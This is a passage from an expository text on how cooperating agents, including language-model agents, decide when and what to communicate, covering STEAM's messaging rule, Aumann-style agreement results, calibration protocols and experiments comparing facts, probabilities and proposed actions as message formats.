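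They also found a class of tasks that are easier to plan for, whether or not the agents can communicate at a cost. For example, two robots on a grid might be trying to meet as soon as possible. Each knows its own position but cannot see the other, and its moves sometimes fail. The task has independent transitions if neither robot's actions affect where the other ends up, and independent observations if neither robot's actions affect what the other sees. An obstacle that both robots can push would break the first condition, and a flashlight that lights up the other robot's surroundings would break the second.

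If both conditions hold and the combined observations reveal the full state, the planning problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete. A silent robot can then choose its next move from its present position and the time, without remembering its whole history. On a 10 × 10 grid over 20 steps, its policy has 2,000 entries, instead of one for every possible history. If the robots can talk at a penalty, each must also remember the state at their last exchange, which makes the policy larger but still manageable. Silent planning is even easier with a single fixed meeting place and the same penalty for every move, since each robot can take its own best route there. The robots in the household tasks are not independent in this way, because one can move an object that the other is looking for.

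In *Optimal communication and control strategies in a multi-agent MDP problem*, Sudhakara, Kartik and colleagues (2021) calculated how the value of communicating depends on its cost. In their example, two defenders each guard one site and can see only whether their own site is under attack. The team incurs a cost of 20 for every step in which at least one site is under attack, and an extra 150 if both defenders act at the same time. They therefore need to take turns, which is easier if each knows whether the other's site is under attack. The table shows the expected total cost in one version of the problem, with later costs counted slightly less than earlier ones.

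| Price of an exchange | Best policy | Never talk | Always talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.86 | 120.42 | 105.86 |
| 1 | 108.45 | 120.42 | 116.12 |
| 2 | 111.05 | 120.42 | 126.37 |
| 4 | 116.24 | 120.42 | 146.89 |
| 8 | 120.42 | 120.42 | 187.96 |

When talking is free, constant sharing does as well as any other strategy, as the theorem predicts. Constant sharing becomes worse than silence at a price of about 1.4. Selective talking is still better than silence at a price of 4, but by 8 the defenders do best if they never talk.

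Up to a price of 4 in the table, each extra unit of price adds about 10.3 to the cost of always talking and about 2.6 to the cost of the best policy. The best policy must therefore use about a quarter as many exchanges, counting later ones slightly less. The same policy would cost 105.86 if talking were free, so the other three-quarters of the exchanges do not improve the defence.

### A rule for deciding when to speak

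Finding the best message policy is usually impractical, so designers often use a simpler rule that considers one message at a time. Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, derived one for STEAM, a system that coordinated simulated helicopter pilots and soccer players. Suppose an agent learns that the team has finished a task, and must decide whether to tell the others. Let

- B be the reward if everyone stops the task together,
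- τ be the probability that some teammates do not know that it is finished,
- C_mt be the cost of the resulting miscoordination, and
- C_c be the cost of the message.

If the agent speaks, the team can expect B − C_c. If it stays silent, the team can expect B − τ·C_mt. Speaking is therefore better when

τ · C_mt > C_c.

A message is worth sending when the probability of miscoordination times its cost is greater than the cost of the message. If teammates have a 30% chance of missing the news, and missing it would cost 10, a message is worth sending if it costs less than 3.

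The STEAM pilots did not announce that they had passed a waypoint in good visibility, because the others had probably noticed and little harm would follow if they had not. They did report enemy tanks, even though the others had probably seen those too, because much more harm would follow if they had not.

An agent may also be unsure whether its news matters. Let δ be the probability that the tanks really do make the planned route impossible, and let C_n be the nuisance cost of calling off the plan for no reason. The rule becomes

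δ · τ · C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) · C_n.

In the example above, suppose the message costs 2, a false alarm costs 1, and the agent is only 50% sure. The expected benefit falls to 1.5 while the expected cost rises to 2.5, so the agent should not call off the plan. Tambe gave such agents a milder message that reports a possible threat without telling the team to stop.

The agents still have to estimate these quantities. STEAM used rough values of low, medium and high, and assumed that teammates in the same place could see the same things. An agent will say too little if it overestimates what its partner knows and too much if it underestimates it.

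An agent that considers one message at a time can also miss the benefit of an exchange. In the two-coin task, a report helps only if both agents report, so an agent that expects its partner to stay silent will conclude that its own report is worthless. If both agents reason this way, neither speaks, although two reports would guarantee success.

Designers still use rules of this kind. *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (2026) studies agents that incur a penalty each time they use a channel. Because the full problem is NEXP-complete, each agent weighs only the immediate value of a message against its penalty. The penalty depends heavily on the message's form. An English status report takes about 1,480 bits, while a coded message giving only a survivor's location takes 18.

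### The helicopter experiment

Pynadath and Tambe tested the STEAM rule against always reporting and never reporting. Two helicopters, Escort and Transport, fly ten units in a straight line to a destination. An enemy radar is at one of eight points along the way, each equally likely, and neither pilot knows which. Escort covers one unit per step and destroys the radar on reaching it. While the radar is working, Transport has to fly close to the ground to avoid being shot down, and there it covers only half a unit per step.

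Once Escort has destroyed the radar, Transport can climb and double its speed, but only if it knows the radar is gone. The probability that Transport sees this depends on its distance from the radar and on a visibility setting between 0 (never) and 1 (always). Otherwise it relies on a message from Escort, which reduces the team's reward by between 0 and 1. The team earns a fixed reward for each step a helicopter spends at the destination, so it earns more if Transport arrives sooner.

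Pynadath and Tambe varied visibility and message cost in steps of 0.1, which gives 121 combinations. For each, they calculated the exact expected reward under several communication rules for Escort. The always-report rule comes from joint intentions theory, in which an agent that learns the team has achieved a shared goal must make this common knowledge. They ran the STEAM rule with a low and a medium setting for the cost of miscoordination.

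They compared each rule with a "locally optimal" one, in which Escort decides only once, when it destroys the radar, whether reporting this immediately would be better than never reporting it. Escort considers every position Transport might be in and everything that might happen afterwards. The table shows how much expected reward the team loses by using a simpler rule.

| Rule for Escort | Mean loss | Largest loss |
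|---|---|---|
| Never report | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| Always report | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| STEAM, low miscoordination cost | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium miscoordination cost | 0.083 | 0.587 |

Never reporting does worst when messages are free and Transport cannot see the radar's destruction. Under the movement rules, a report then saves Transport five to nine steps, depending on where the radar was, with an average of seven, so the loss of 0.700 works out to 0.1 per step. Always reporting does worst when a message costs 1 and Transport is certain to see the destruction, because the report then incurs the full cost and saves no steps.

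Staying silent is better than always reporting once a message costs more than some threshold. That threshold is 0.7 if Transport never sees the destruction. It falls the better Transport can see, and reaches zero if Transport always sees the destruction.

The near-tie between never and always reporting reflects the range of conditions that Pynadath and Tambe chose. They weighted all 121 combinations equally, and many of them had a high penalty for sending messages or good visibility. With a low penalty and poor visibility, always reporting would have done much better than never reporting.

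STEAM did better on average because it usually followed whichever of the two simple rules suited the conditions. But for any visibility and message cost, it either always reported or never did. The locally optimal rule also depends on how far Transport still has to go. With no visibility and a message cost of 0.7, reporting a radar is worthwhile near the start of the route, where the news is worth up to 0.9, but not near the end, where it is worth 0.5. STEAM tended to send too many messages when visibility was poor and the message cost was high. An earlier study had found this in a more realistic helicopter simulation and treated it as an isolated case.

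The locally optimal rule took less than five seconds to compute. Pynadath and Tambe also searched for the best policy without restricting when Escort could speak. This search took more than 150 minutes for each combination and improved the expected reward by only 0.011 on average and 0.120 at most. When visibility was good, it found a policy that nobody had programmed. After destroying the radar, Escort waits one step and watches how far Transport moves. If Transport has sped up, it must have seen the destruction, so Escort doesn't send a message. If Transport is still flying slowly, Escort reports that the radar is gone.

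## Do agents who exchange beliefs come to agree on the truth?

Agents often cannot send each other everything they have seen. They can instead send a single number, the probability they give to an event, such as 70% that the victim is behind the left door. Ideal agents who keep exchanging these probabilities will end up agreeing, usually soon. But the probability they agree on may be far from the one they would reach by pooling their evidence.

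### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considers two people, here called Alice and Bob, who each give a probability to the same event. The theorem has three premises:

- Alice and Bob have a common prior, meaning that before they saw any evidence they gave the same probability to every possible state of the world.
- Each has updated on their own evidence by Bayes' rule. The resulting probability is called a posterior.
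- Their posteriors are common knowledge. Both know the two numbers, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

If all three premises hold, the two posteriors are equal, even if they rest on completely different evidence. Honesty matters for the third premise because posteriors become common knowledge when people tell them to each other and trust each other.

The proof uses the set of states that common knowledge leaves open. Alice's possible observations divide this set into groups. Her posterior must be the same number, q₁, in every group, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The event therefore has probability q₁ in the set as a whole. The same argument with Bob's observations gives q₂. But the event has only one probability in that set, so q₁ = q₂.

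Two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Aumann shows this with four abstract states, which could be four cupboards in a row. An apple is equally likely to be in any of them, and Alice and Bob each estimate the probability that it is at an end of the row, in cupboard 1 or 4. Alice knows which half of the row it is in. Bob knows only whether it is in cupboard 4. The apple is in cupboard 1, so Alice's posterior is ½ and Bob's is ⅓. Each can work out the other's posterior, yet they disagree. The posteriors are not common knowledge, because Bob thinks the apple might be in cupboard 3, and in that case Alice could not tell whether his posterior was ⅓ or 1.

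### Agreeing step by step

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, studied how a conversation could make the numbers common knowledge. The agents take turns announcing their current probabilities. After each announcement, the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have announced something else. With the cupboards, this goes as follows:

1. Alice announces ½. She would have done so wherever the apple was, so Bob learns nothing.
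2. Bob announces ⅓. If the apple were in cupboard 4 he would have announced 1, so Alice can rule that cupboard out.
3. Alice announces ½ again. If the apple were in cupboard 3 she would now have announced 0, so Bob can rule that one out too.
4. Bob is left with cupboards 1 and 2, and announces ½.

They now agree on ½, which is also what they would believe if they had pooled their evidence. Alice's second announcement was informative even though her number had not changed.

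Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that this process always ends in agreement if each agent has a finite number of possible observations. The announcements can rule out new states only finitely many times. Once they stop, the posteriors are common knowledge and Aumann's theorem applies.

Agents can move toward agreement without changing the probabilities they announce. For any number n, there is a case in which both agents repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and then agree. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, also construct a conversation in which the agents announce ¼ four times in a row and then settle on ¾. They prove that ideal reasoners could have produced any finite sequence of probabilities, as long as once someone announces 0 or 1, every later announcement is the same. Announced probabilities are therefore weak evidence that agents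 reasoned badly, unless one also knows what the agents saw.

### How long agreement takes

If agents needed as many messages as they have facts, they might as well send the facts. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), expected something like this to be the obstacle to agreement, but proved that it is not. Two agents with a common prior who take turns announcing their probabilities will be within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

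1/(δε²)

announcements. For example, 64 announcements are enough to bring them within ¼ of each other with probability at least ¾.

Two bits per message are enough, even though an exact probability could take many digits to write down. The speaker reports only whether its probability is well above, well below or close to that of an imaginary listener who has heard the conversation and seen nothing else. This takes more messages than sending exact probabilities, but still on the order of 1/(δε²). For a fixed δ, the agents therefore need on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much they know. By contrast, two agents who each hold a string of n bits need to exchange on the order of n bits to approximate a typical function of both strings.

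To see why the bound does not depend on how much they know, let a be the number Alice announces and b be Bob's number after he hears it. Bob now knows a as well as his own evidence. Across all the cases in which Alice would announce a, his new number must average a. In Aaronson's illustration, Bob gives something a 5% chance and Alice replies that she gives it 90%. She should then expect Bob's next number to be 90% on average, though it may be higher or lower depending on what else he knows. It follows that E[ab] = E[a²], where E is the average over all possible states, and so

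E[b²] − E[a²] = E[(b − a)²].

If they still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the right-hand side is more than δε², so each such announcement raises the mean square of the current number by more than δε². The mean square of a probability is at most 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such announcements. In the cupboard example, the mean square rises from ¼ to ⅓ to ⅜, where the agents agree.

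The bound's probability of agreement is calculated from the agents' shared prior. If that prior is wrong, the real world may keep producing cases that the agents considered almost impossible, and the bound does not cover those. The bound also assumes that the agents can compute their posteriors. Aaronson gives a procedure for imitating such ideal agents, and its running time also does not depend on how much the agents know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is far too slow to use.

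### Agreeing without learning anything

In the two-coin task, both agents announce a 50% chance that the coins match, so they agree at once. Aumann's premises all hold, but the agents learn nothing about whether the coins match, which they could work out by combining what they know.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare. If the prior is picked at random, then with probability 1 the agents reach in one step the answer they would have reached by pooling their evidence. Different observations then lead to different posteriors, so each agent can infer the other's observation from the number it announces. Suppose the second coin lands heads 50.1% of the time. The agent who sees the first coin will announce 50.1% if it is heads and 49.9% if it is tails, so the partner can tell which side came up.

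This works only if both agents know the exact bias and report their probabilities to a tenth of a percent. If they round to whole percentages, they both announce 50% again. Real agents usually round, so I would not rely much on the rarity result.

A probability also does not show how much evidence is behind it. Aumann describes people who start with no idea how biased a coin is. One who has seen a single head gives a ⅔ chance of heads on the next toss, and so does one who has seen three heads and a tail. A partner who hears "⅔" does not know how much weight to give it. Ideal agents will still reach the same number if they keep announcing their updated probabilities.

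### When agreement implies accuracy

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, asked when agents who agree must also be accurate, meaning close to what they would believe if each knew the other's evidence. Their answer depends on whether the agents' evidence is substitutable or complementary. Two pieces of evidence are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements if each is worth more.

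One can measure the value of evidence by how much it reduces the expected squared error of the best estimate. In the rescue problem, where each rescuer's signal is right 80% of the time, the error is 0.25 with no signal, 0.16 with one and about 0.118 with both. One signal is worth 0.09 alone but about 0.042 to someone who already has the other, so the signals are substitutes. In the two-coin task, seeing one coin is worth nothing alone and 0.25 to someone who has seen the other.

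The condition that Frongillo and colleagues use, called rectangle substitutes, must hold at the start and also after anything the agents might learn about each other. Suppose everyone knows that Alice's signal is in some set S and Bob's is in some set T. In a table with Alice's signals as rows and Bob's as columns, the remaining possibilities form a rectangle. Let Y be the quantity they are estimating, let σ and τ be Alice's and Bob's exact signals, and let μ be the expected value of Y given whatever is in the brackets after it. For every S and T, the condition is

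E[(Y − μ(S,τ))²] − E[(Y − μ(σ,τ))²] ≤ E[(Y − μ(S,T))²] − E[(Y − μ(σ,T))²],

where the averages cover only cases in that rectangle. The left side is the worth of Alice's exact signal to someone who knows Bob's. The right side is its worth to someone who knows only S and T. With the coins, before anyone has spoken, the left side is ¼ and the right side is 0.

If the condition holds, any conversation that leads to agreement also leads to accuracy. First, when Alice's and Bob's numbers are almost always close, Bob can already predict Alice's number fairly well, so he would learn little from hearing it. Second, Alice may know details that can't be inferred from her number, but they barely affect her own estimate. Since the evidence is substitutable, they would help Bob even less, because he also knows his own signal. So Bob would hardly change his mind if he saw all of Alice's evidence. The second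 step fails in the coin example, where the detail missing from Alice's number is useless to an outsider but gives Bob the answer.

The theorem's bound is loose. If a quarter of the mean squared gap between the agents' numbers is at most ε, each agent's mean squared distance from the pooled answer is at most 10ε^(1/3). The bound therefore allows two agents whose numbers typically differ by only 0.002 to both be about 0.3 away from the pooled answer. The theorem is more useful for identifying which kinds of evidence make agreement informative than for predicting the size of an error.

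Teams that divide their work often have complementary evidence, as in Chu and Shen's connector example. They can avoid the problem by exchanging probabilities for a different question, such as whether an agent's own coin is heads.

### Calibration in place of Bayesian reasoning

No real agent can do perfect Bayesian reasoning. If describing the state of the world takes 10,000 bits, a prior must cover 2^10,000 states. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces perfect Bayesian reasoning with a condition checkable against a track record.

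In one imagined setting, a doctor and a predictive model discuss a new case each day and then learn the outcome. The doctor is calibrated if, among all the patients given a 70% chance of having a disease, about 70% have it. Conversation calibration requires this to hold even when the cases are grouped by the partner's latest prediction. For instance, among the patients for whom the model announced 40% and the doctor replied with 70%, about 70% must have the disease. An ideal Bayesian's numbers would be right given the whole conversation, but conversation calibration considers only the latest two numbers.

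If both parties are conversation-calibrated over a long enough series of days, their predictions come within ε of each other in about 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. This is essentially Aaronson's bound, proved by a similar argument from much weaker premises. In the example, the true frequency is 70%, so the doctor's mean squared error on those patients is lower than the model's by (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09. Every round that leaves many large disagreements therefore reduces the error by a noticeable amount, and since the error cannot fall below zero, the number of such rounds is limited. The agreed predictions are also more accurate than the ones the parties started with.

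Bayesians with a correct prior are automatically conversation-calibrated. For other agents, Collina and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that makes any predictive model conversation-calibrated by learning from past outcomes, so an agent that never observes outcomes cannot use it. To guarantee agreement within ε on a fraction 1−δ of days, the algorithm may need a record on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) days. For agreement within 0.1 on 90% of days, that is about a billion days, before counting a constant factor.

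Calibration does not ensure accuracy in the coin example. Two agents who always announce a 50% chance that the coins match are perfectly conversation-calibrated, because the coins do match half the time. To get accuracy as well, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) require in *Collaborative Prediction* that each party make good use of its own evidence. They also require the evidence to meet a condition that is more general than the substitutes condition. Whenever some predictor that uses both parties' evidence beats a constant guess, a predictor that uses only one party's evidence must also beat it, if only slightly. The coins fail this condition because seeing one coin does not help predict whether the two match.

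They also prove that, for any prior, the estimate ideal Bayesians agree on is at least as accurate as the best linear function of their combined evidence. But with two fair coins, the best linear function is a constant 50%.

### Which premises do language-model agents meet?

Common knowledge of the announced numbers is the easiest of Aumann's premises to arrange, since two agents can read the same transcript. But a listener also needs to know what its partner would have announced in other circumstances. Bob can rule out cupboard 3 only because he knows Alice can tell the two halves of the row apart. A developer could give agents this knowledge by describing in each agent's prompt what the other can see.

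The evidence that language-model agents update their beliefs as Bayesians is mixed. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that they are approximately Bayesian, because a model turns the history in its prompt into a probability distribution over what comes next. Filbry and colleagues' results support this mainly for newer models that reason step by step. It seems harder to draw the right conclusion from a partner's unchanged number, as Bob must, than to update on a plain fact.

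The result that agents cannot agree to disagree still holds when they make certain errors in processing information, and Geanakoplos (1989) worked out which ones. One requirement is that agents are "nondeluded", meaning they never rule out the true state. A model that misreads a log and becomes certain of something false does not meet this requirement.

Agents with a shared goal have no reason to lie, but the probabilities they state may still not reflect what they have seen. An agent that copies its partner's probability will agree immediately and contribute nothing. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) found that, averaged over many conversations between language models, agreement in their internal representations lagged behind agreement in what they wrote. Stated probabilities can also be badly calibrated. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues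 (2026) found that correcting the calibration made these probabilities much more useful to a partner.

Language models can also fail to agree when they should. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) tested groups in which some agents misbehave. Classical theory guarantees that a suitable algorithm will bring the other agents to agreement if fewer than a third misbehave. Prompted language models, which are not guaranteed to follow such an algorithm, sometimes failed to agree even when the misbehaving share was well below a third.

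Copies of one model seem to be the best candidates for a common prior. Aaronson notes that tracing people's different priors back to their causes may lead to questions about their DNA. With two copies of a model, one only has to go back to where their prompts diverge. If the prompts differ only in the evidence they contain, it is reasonable to treat the shared model as the source of a common prior. But a prompt that tells one copy to be a sceptic may change its probabilities without giving it any evidence about the world.

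Agents with a common prior and the same evidence must give the same probability. Models given identical prompts only partly fit this description, since in Smolin and Wilder's tests a model's answer depended partly on its chain of reasoning. Filbry and colleagues also got inconsistent answers from separate conversations, which raises further doubt because no single prior would produce them.

A common prior can also be wrong, and copies of a model are likely to share the same blind spots. *TRACE* (2026) therefore treats their consensus as weak evidence. Under a standard approximation, a majority vote among n agents whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is worth as much as one among

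n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. If ρ is 0.5, five copies are worth about 1.7 independent agents, and a hundred copies are worth just under two. Using different models may lower the correlation, but it also makes a common prior less plausible.

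## What must a message contain?

In the two-coin task, agents who exchange probabilities agree at once and learn nothing, while agents who exchange what they have seen solve the problem. What agents send can therefore matter as much as whether they talk. An agent that knows which connector a customer ordered has three kinds of message to choose from:

- a raw fact, such as "the order was for type A"
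- a probability, such as "there is a 50% chance that we delivered the right one"
- a proposed action, such as "accept the delivery"

A message that gives raw facts is usually the longest, and it leaves the reasoning to the receiver. A probability sums up what the evidence means to the sender. A proposed action is the shortest, but it doesn't show how sure the sender is.

Chu and Shen name three requirements for a message to work. The format must preserve the information the joint answer depends on, the sender must select the relevant evidence, and the receiver must use it correctly. A team that fails any of these gets the wrong answer, but its final score does not show which one it failed, so their experiments from November 2026 test the three separately on small artificial tasks with an exact Bayesian answer. The agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, with some checks on Gemma 4 E4B,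 all small open models far behind the best of that year. When agents sent facts, they chose which ones to send and software copied the values, so a sender could omit a fact but not misstate it.

### What probabilities leave out

Chu and Shen score a forecast by its log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. The loss is 0 for a certain and correct forecast and 0.693 for a 50% forecast. The lowest average loss achievable with information Z is the conditional entropy H(Y | Z), which measures how much uncertainty about the answer Y remains once Z is known.

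Let U be all the agents' private evidence, S what they all know, and P* the exact probabilities that a perfect Bayesian would report from each agent's evidence. The reporting loss is

Δ_P = H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U) = I(Y; U | S, P*).

The last term is the information the evidence would still give about the answer to someone who had already heard every report. Because the reports in P* are exact, Δ_P measures the information lost to the reporting format even when no agent makes a mistake. In the connector problem, both agents always report 50%, so a listener's loss is 0.693, while someone who knew both connector types would have a loss of 0. The reporting loss is the difference, 0.693, which is all the information the evidence contained about the answer.

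Probabilities can also preserve everything. In the monitoring task, three agents each read an instrument that is right 70% of the time, and all three see the same inspection of a machine. The instruments err independently. Each agent's probability then reveals its reading, and a simple formula combines the reports. If O₁, O₂ and O₃ are the odds that the three agents give to a fault, and O_S is the odds from the inspection alone, the combined odds are

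O = O₁ · O₂ · O₃ / O_S².

The division is necessary because every agent's odds already include the inspection, which should count only once. Suppose the inspection gives odds of 3 to 1 that there is a fault, and two instruments point to a fault while one points against it. The agents report odds of 7, 7 and 9/7, whose product is 63. Dividing by 9 gives the correct odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5%. Without the division, the team would be more than 98% sure of a fault.

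This formula gave the exact answer from both Qwen models' reports for all 32 possible patterns of readings. The average loss was 0.440, the same as when the agents sent their readings. Averaging their probabilities gave 0.514, and multiplying the odds without the correction gave 0.560.

The compatibility task is a longer version of the connector problem. One agent sees an order and the other sees the product, and they must decide whether the product has the right connector and meets the order's capacity and temperature requirements. Combining the agents' probabilities with the corrected formula gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When a fixed rule passed on the specifications instead, the final model was right in all 60. All three models had the same scores. Both Qwen models reported exact probabilities, so their errors came from the message format.

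The score of 44 is worse than it looks. Neither agent can report more than a 50% chance of a match, because it does not know the other connector. Across all 64 combinations, including four that Chu and Shen set aside for development, the pooled probabilities give 46 right answers, the same number a team would get by always answering "incompatible".

Chu and Shen also checked whether Δ_P predicts how much a team loses by sending probabilities. They gave each of two agents a noisy sensor reading and one bit of a code. Whether the two bits matched was a clue to the answer, but neither bit was informative alone. By changing how reliable the sensors and the clue were, they produced nine reporting losses between 0 and 0.693. For Qwen3.5-27B, the extra loss from pooling probabilities was within 0.020 of Δ_P in all nine cases. The prediction was much less accurate for Qwen3.5-9B, which misjudged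 some of its own probabilities and often made mistakes even when it had all the evidence.

### Asking before telling

Sending facts avoids the reporting loss, but there may be too many to send. In the lookup task, one agent has a manual that gives a yes-or-no service decision for each of 16 or 64 error codes. The other agent knows which code the machine is showing. If the agent with the manual has to send a message without knowing the code, it cannot tell which entry the other agent needs.

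Computer scientists call this the INDEX problem, a standard example in communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to compute something from separate inputs. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), a set of lecture notes, explains why a one-way message has to be long. Suppose the manual has n entries and the message has n − 1 bits. There are 2ⁿ possible manuals but only half as many messages, so at least two manuals must lead to the same message. If the receiver needs an entry where those two manuals differ, it will give the same answer for both and be wrong for one of them.

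Allowing some errors does not remove the need for a long message. If n is large and the message has at most n/10 bits, the receiver is wrong at least one time in eight for a random manual and a random code. Each message fixes the receiver's answers for all n codes. There are so few possible messages that at least half of all manuals differ from every one of these lists of answers in at least a quarter of their entries. The error rate is therefore at least ½ × ¼ = ⅛.

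If the other agent names the code first, its question takes log₂ n bits, rounded up, and the reply takes one bit. The exchange takes 7 bits instead of about 64 for a manual with 64 entries, and 11 instead of about 1,024 for one with 1,024 entries.

The table shows how many of 100 lookup cases each team got right when it could deliver at most 64 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

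| What the agents send | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 52 | 52 |
| Entries that the manual holder selects | 66 | 69 |
| As many entries as fit, in a fixed order | 74 | 74 |
| The code first, then the entry | 100 | 100 |

The fixed rule sent seven entries, which included the right one in only 29 cases, so most of its other correct answers were lucky guesses. The models did worse than this rule because they sent fewer entries than would fit. When the manual holder could see the code from the start, the fixed rule also scored 100, so the gain came from revealing the question, not from the extra turn itself.

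Asking first also stops helping once the whole manual fits in one message. Chu and Shen packed four entries into each hexadecimal digit, which shortened a 64-entry manual and the code to about 30 tokens. Qwen3.5-27B then answered all 50 test cases, with or without asking first.

Asking first also requires more processing, which the number of delivered tokens doesn't measure. With the original format, asking first cut the delivered tokens from 61 to 28 on average, but it took three model calls instead of one, so Qwen3.5-27B processed 12,203 tokens per case instead of 4,680.

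The method also fails if the agent with the question doesn't send it. Gemma sent no code in 32 of 50 exchanges and got 35 answers right, compared with 37 under the fixed rule. It was right in all 16 cases where both the code and the entry reached the final reader. Qwen3.5-9B omitted the code much less often, but when it did, the reader usually gave a confident answer anyway.

Some questions take several exchanges. To identify the boss of George's friend, a team may need one agent to name the friend before another can name the boss. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) proves that a chain of k such facts can require a number of messages proportional to k. If every agent can see the question and one fact answers it, a fixed number of messages is enough however many agents there are. In the paper's tests with Llama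 3.3 70B, asking for one link at a time usually did better than a majority vote, especially on long chains. The vote sometimes did better on chains of four links, perhaps because each extra round adds a chance of error.

Chu and Shen told their agents who should speak first. Models may not work out a good order for themselves, as Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) found in *MT-PingEval*. They gave each of two agents 128 tokens, split equally over a conversation of at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. In games where one agent described an image and the other had to pick it out, all five models did worse when allowed more turns, even though they could have cut a long message into pieces and sent the same words. They did worse mainly because they stopped too early. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the five, used fewer than four turns on average in one of these games when it could have used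 16.

The models improved with more turns in a game where they had to find the one record that two databases shared, but so did a program that proposed a random record each time. With 16 turns, the program beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tests on newer Gemini Flash models showed similar trends. These models may therefore benefit much less from choosing freely when to ask than from being told to ask first.

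### Selecting and using facts

The lookup task has one relevant entry, but most decisions involve many relevant facts that support different answers. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, tested two simple rules for deciding which facts to keep when a group's discussion has to fit into short notes for a final decision-maker. The first keeps the facts that the fewest agents mentioned, since the others probably know the rest. The second keeps the facts relevant to the decision.

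In each task used by Imel and colleagues, four agents held 12 facts about three options. Five facts favoured the best option, three favoured a rival and four were irrelevant. The researchers varied which facts everyone held and which only one agent held, without changing the facts themselves. With Qwen2.5-7B making the decision, keeping the rarest facts gave 64.0% correct answers, about the same as keeping random ones (64.5%). Keeping the relevant facts gave 72.6%, almost as good as keeping everything (73.1%).

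However, when only one agent knew each useful fact and everyone knew the misleading ones, the relevance rule scored 20 to 32 points below the rarity rule across the models tested. The misleading facts were relevant too, so the relevance rule readmitted them. Under every rule, accuracy depended on how strongly the selected facts favoured the best option. A sender can't select facts on that basis without already knowing which option is best.

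The decision-maker can also misuse facts that reach it. The notes in this experiment labelled each fact with the agents that held it, and the models gave extra weight to facts with many holders. These agents had not observed the fact independently, so the number of holders was no evidence for the option that fact favoured. Removing or shuffling the labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points when the misleading facts were common.

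Chu and Shen isolated the receiver's part more completely. They gave Qwen3.5-27B an entire 1,024-entry manual in hexadecimal, along with the code. The complete message fitted within the 256-token limit. The model found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. When they repeated the test with identical prompts but raised the model's reasoning limit from 4,096 tokens to 32,768, it got all 25 right. Missing evidence therefore cannot explain the three errors.

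A team that asked for the entry also got all 25 right, with the smaller reasoning limit and only 28 delivered tokens. But it processed about eight times as many tokens in total as the single reader did with the same limit, so a short message doesn't always save work. A complete message can also leave the receiver with a lot to do.

### Why probabilities can beat proposed actions

When the facts don't fit in a message, agents have to send a summary. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues compared two kinds of summary, probabilities and proposed actions. They began with a problem called chained parities, in which a series of probabilities can carry information that a series of proposed actions loses.

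In the version with three steps, Alice and Bob must choose between action 0 and action 1. Three hidden coin tosses, b₁, b₂ and b₃, are each +1 or −1 with equal chance. Alice sees b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂. The probability that action 1 is correct is

p = 0.50 + 0.20·b₁ + 0.15·b₁b₂ + 0.10·b₁b₂b₃.

Each term adds one new toss to the product before it, and the new toss always belongs to the other agent. An agent that does not know one of the tosses in a term must treat that term as zero, because it is equally likely to be positive or negative. If b₁ is +1, there are four equally likely cases:

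| b₂ | b₃ | Probability that action 1 is correct | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.65 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.45 | 0 |

If b₁ is −1, each probability p becomes 1 − p and the better action switches.

Consider the last row. If the agents exchange probabilities, they find the better action in three messages:

1. Alice knows that b₁ is +1 but not what Bob has seen, so she announces 0.70.
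2. Bob can tell that b₁ is +1, because otherwise she would have announced 0.30. His own toss makes the next term −0.15, so he announces 0.55.
3. Alice can tell that b₂ is −1, because otherwise he would have announced 0.85. The last term is therefore −0.10, and she announces 0.45.

They choose action 0. Now suppose they can only propose actions. Alice proposes 1. Bob works out the same 0.55 and proposes 1. But he would also have proposed 1 if his number had been 0.85, so Alice learns nothing about his toss. She still believes 0.70 and proposes 1 again, and they repeat these proposals for as long as they talk.

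The second weight is smaller than the first, so Bob's toss can change how sure he is but never which action he prefers. Every proposal therefore depends on b₁ alone, and the team picks the worse action whenever b₂ is −1 and b₃ is +1, which happens a quarter of the time.

With these weights, the mistake does little harm, because even the better action is right only 55% of the time in those cases. On average over the table, agents who exchange probabilities choose correctly 72.5% of the time, while agents who exchange actions do so 70% of the time, which Alice could have achieved without talking to Bob.

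Shi and colleagues proved that in longer chains too, each probability message adds the result of one more toss, and the last message equals the probability given all the evidence. This holds only if every sequence of tosses leads to a different probability. If each weight is half the one before, starting from ¼, the tenth toss moves the probability by only about 0.05 percentage points, so agents who round their probabilities would lose its result. The first weight must also be nonzero. Otherwise Alice would announce 0.50 whatever she saw, and exchanging probabilities would fail as it does in the two-coin task.

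### Correcting stated probabilities

The example also assumes that both agents report their probabilities exactly. Shi and colleagues describe two common errors with the formula

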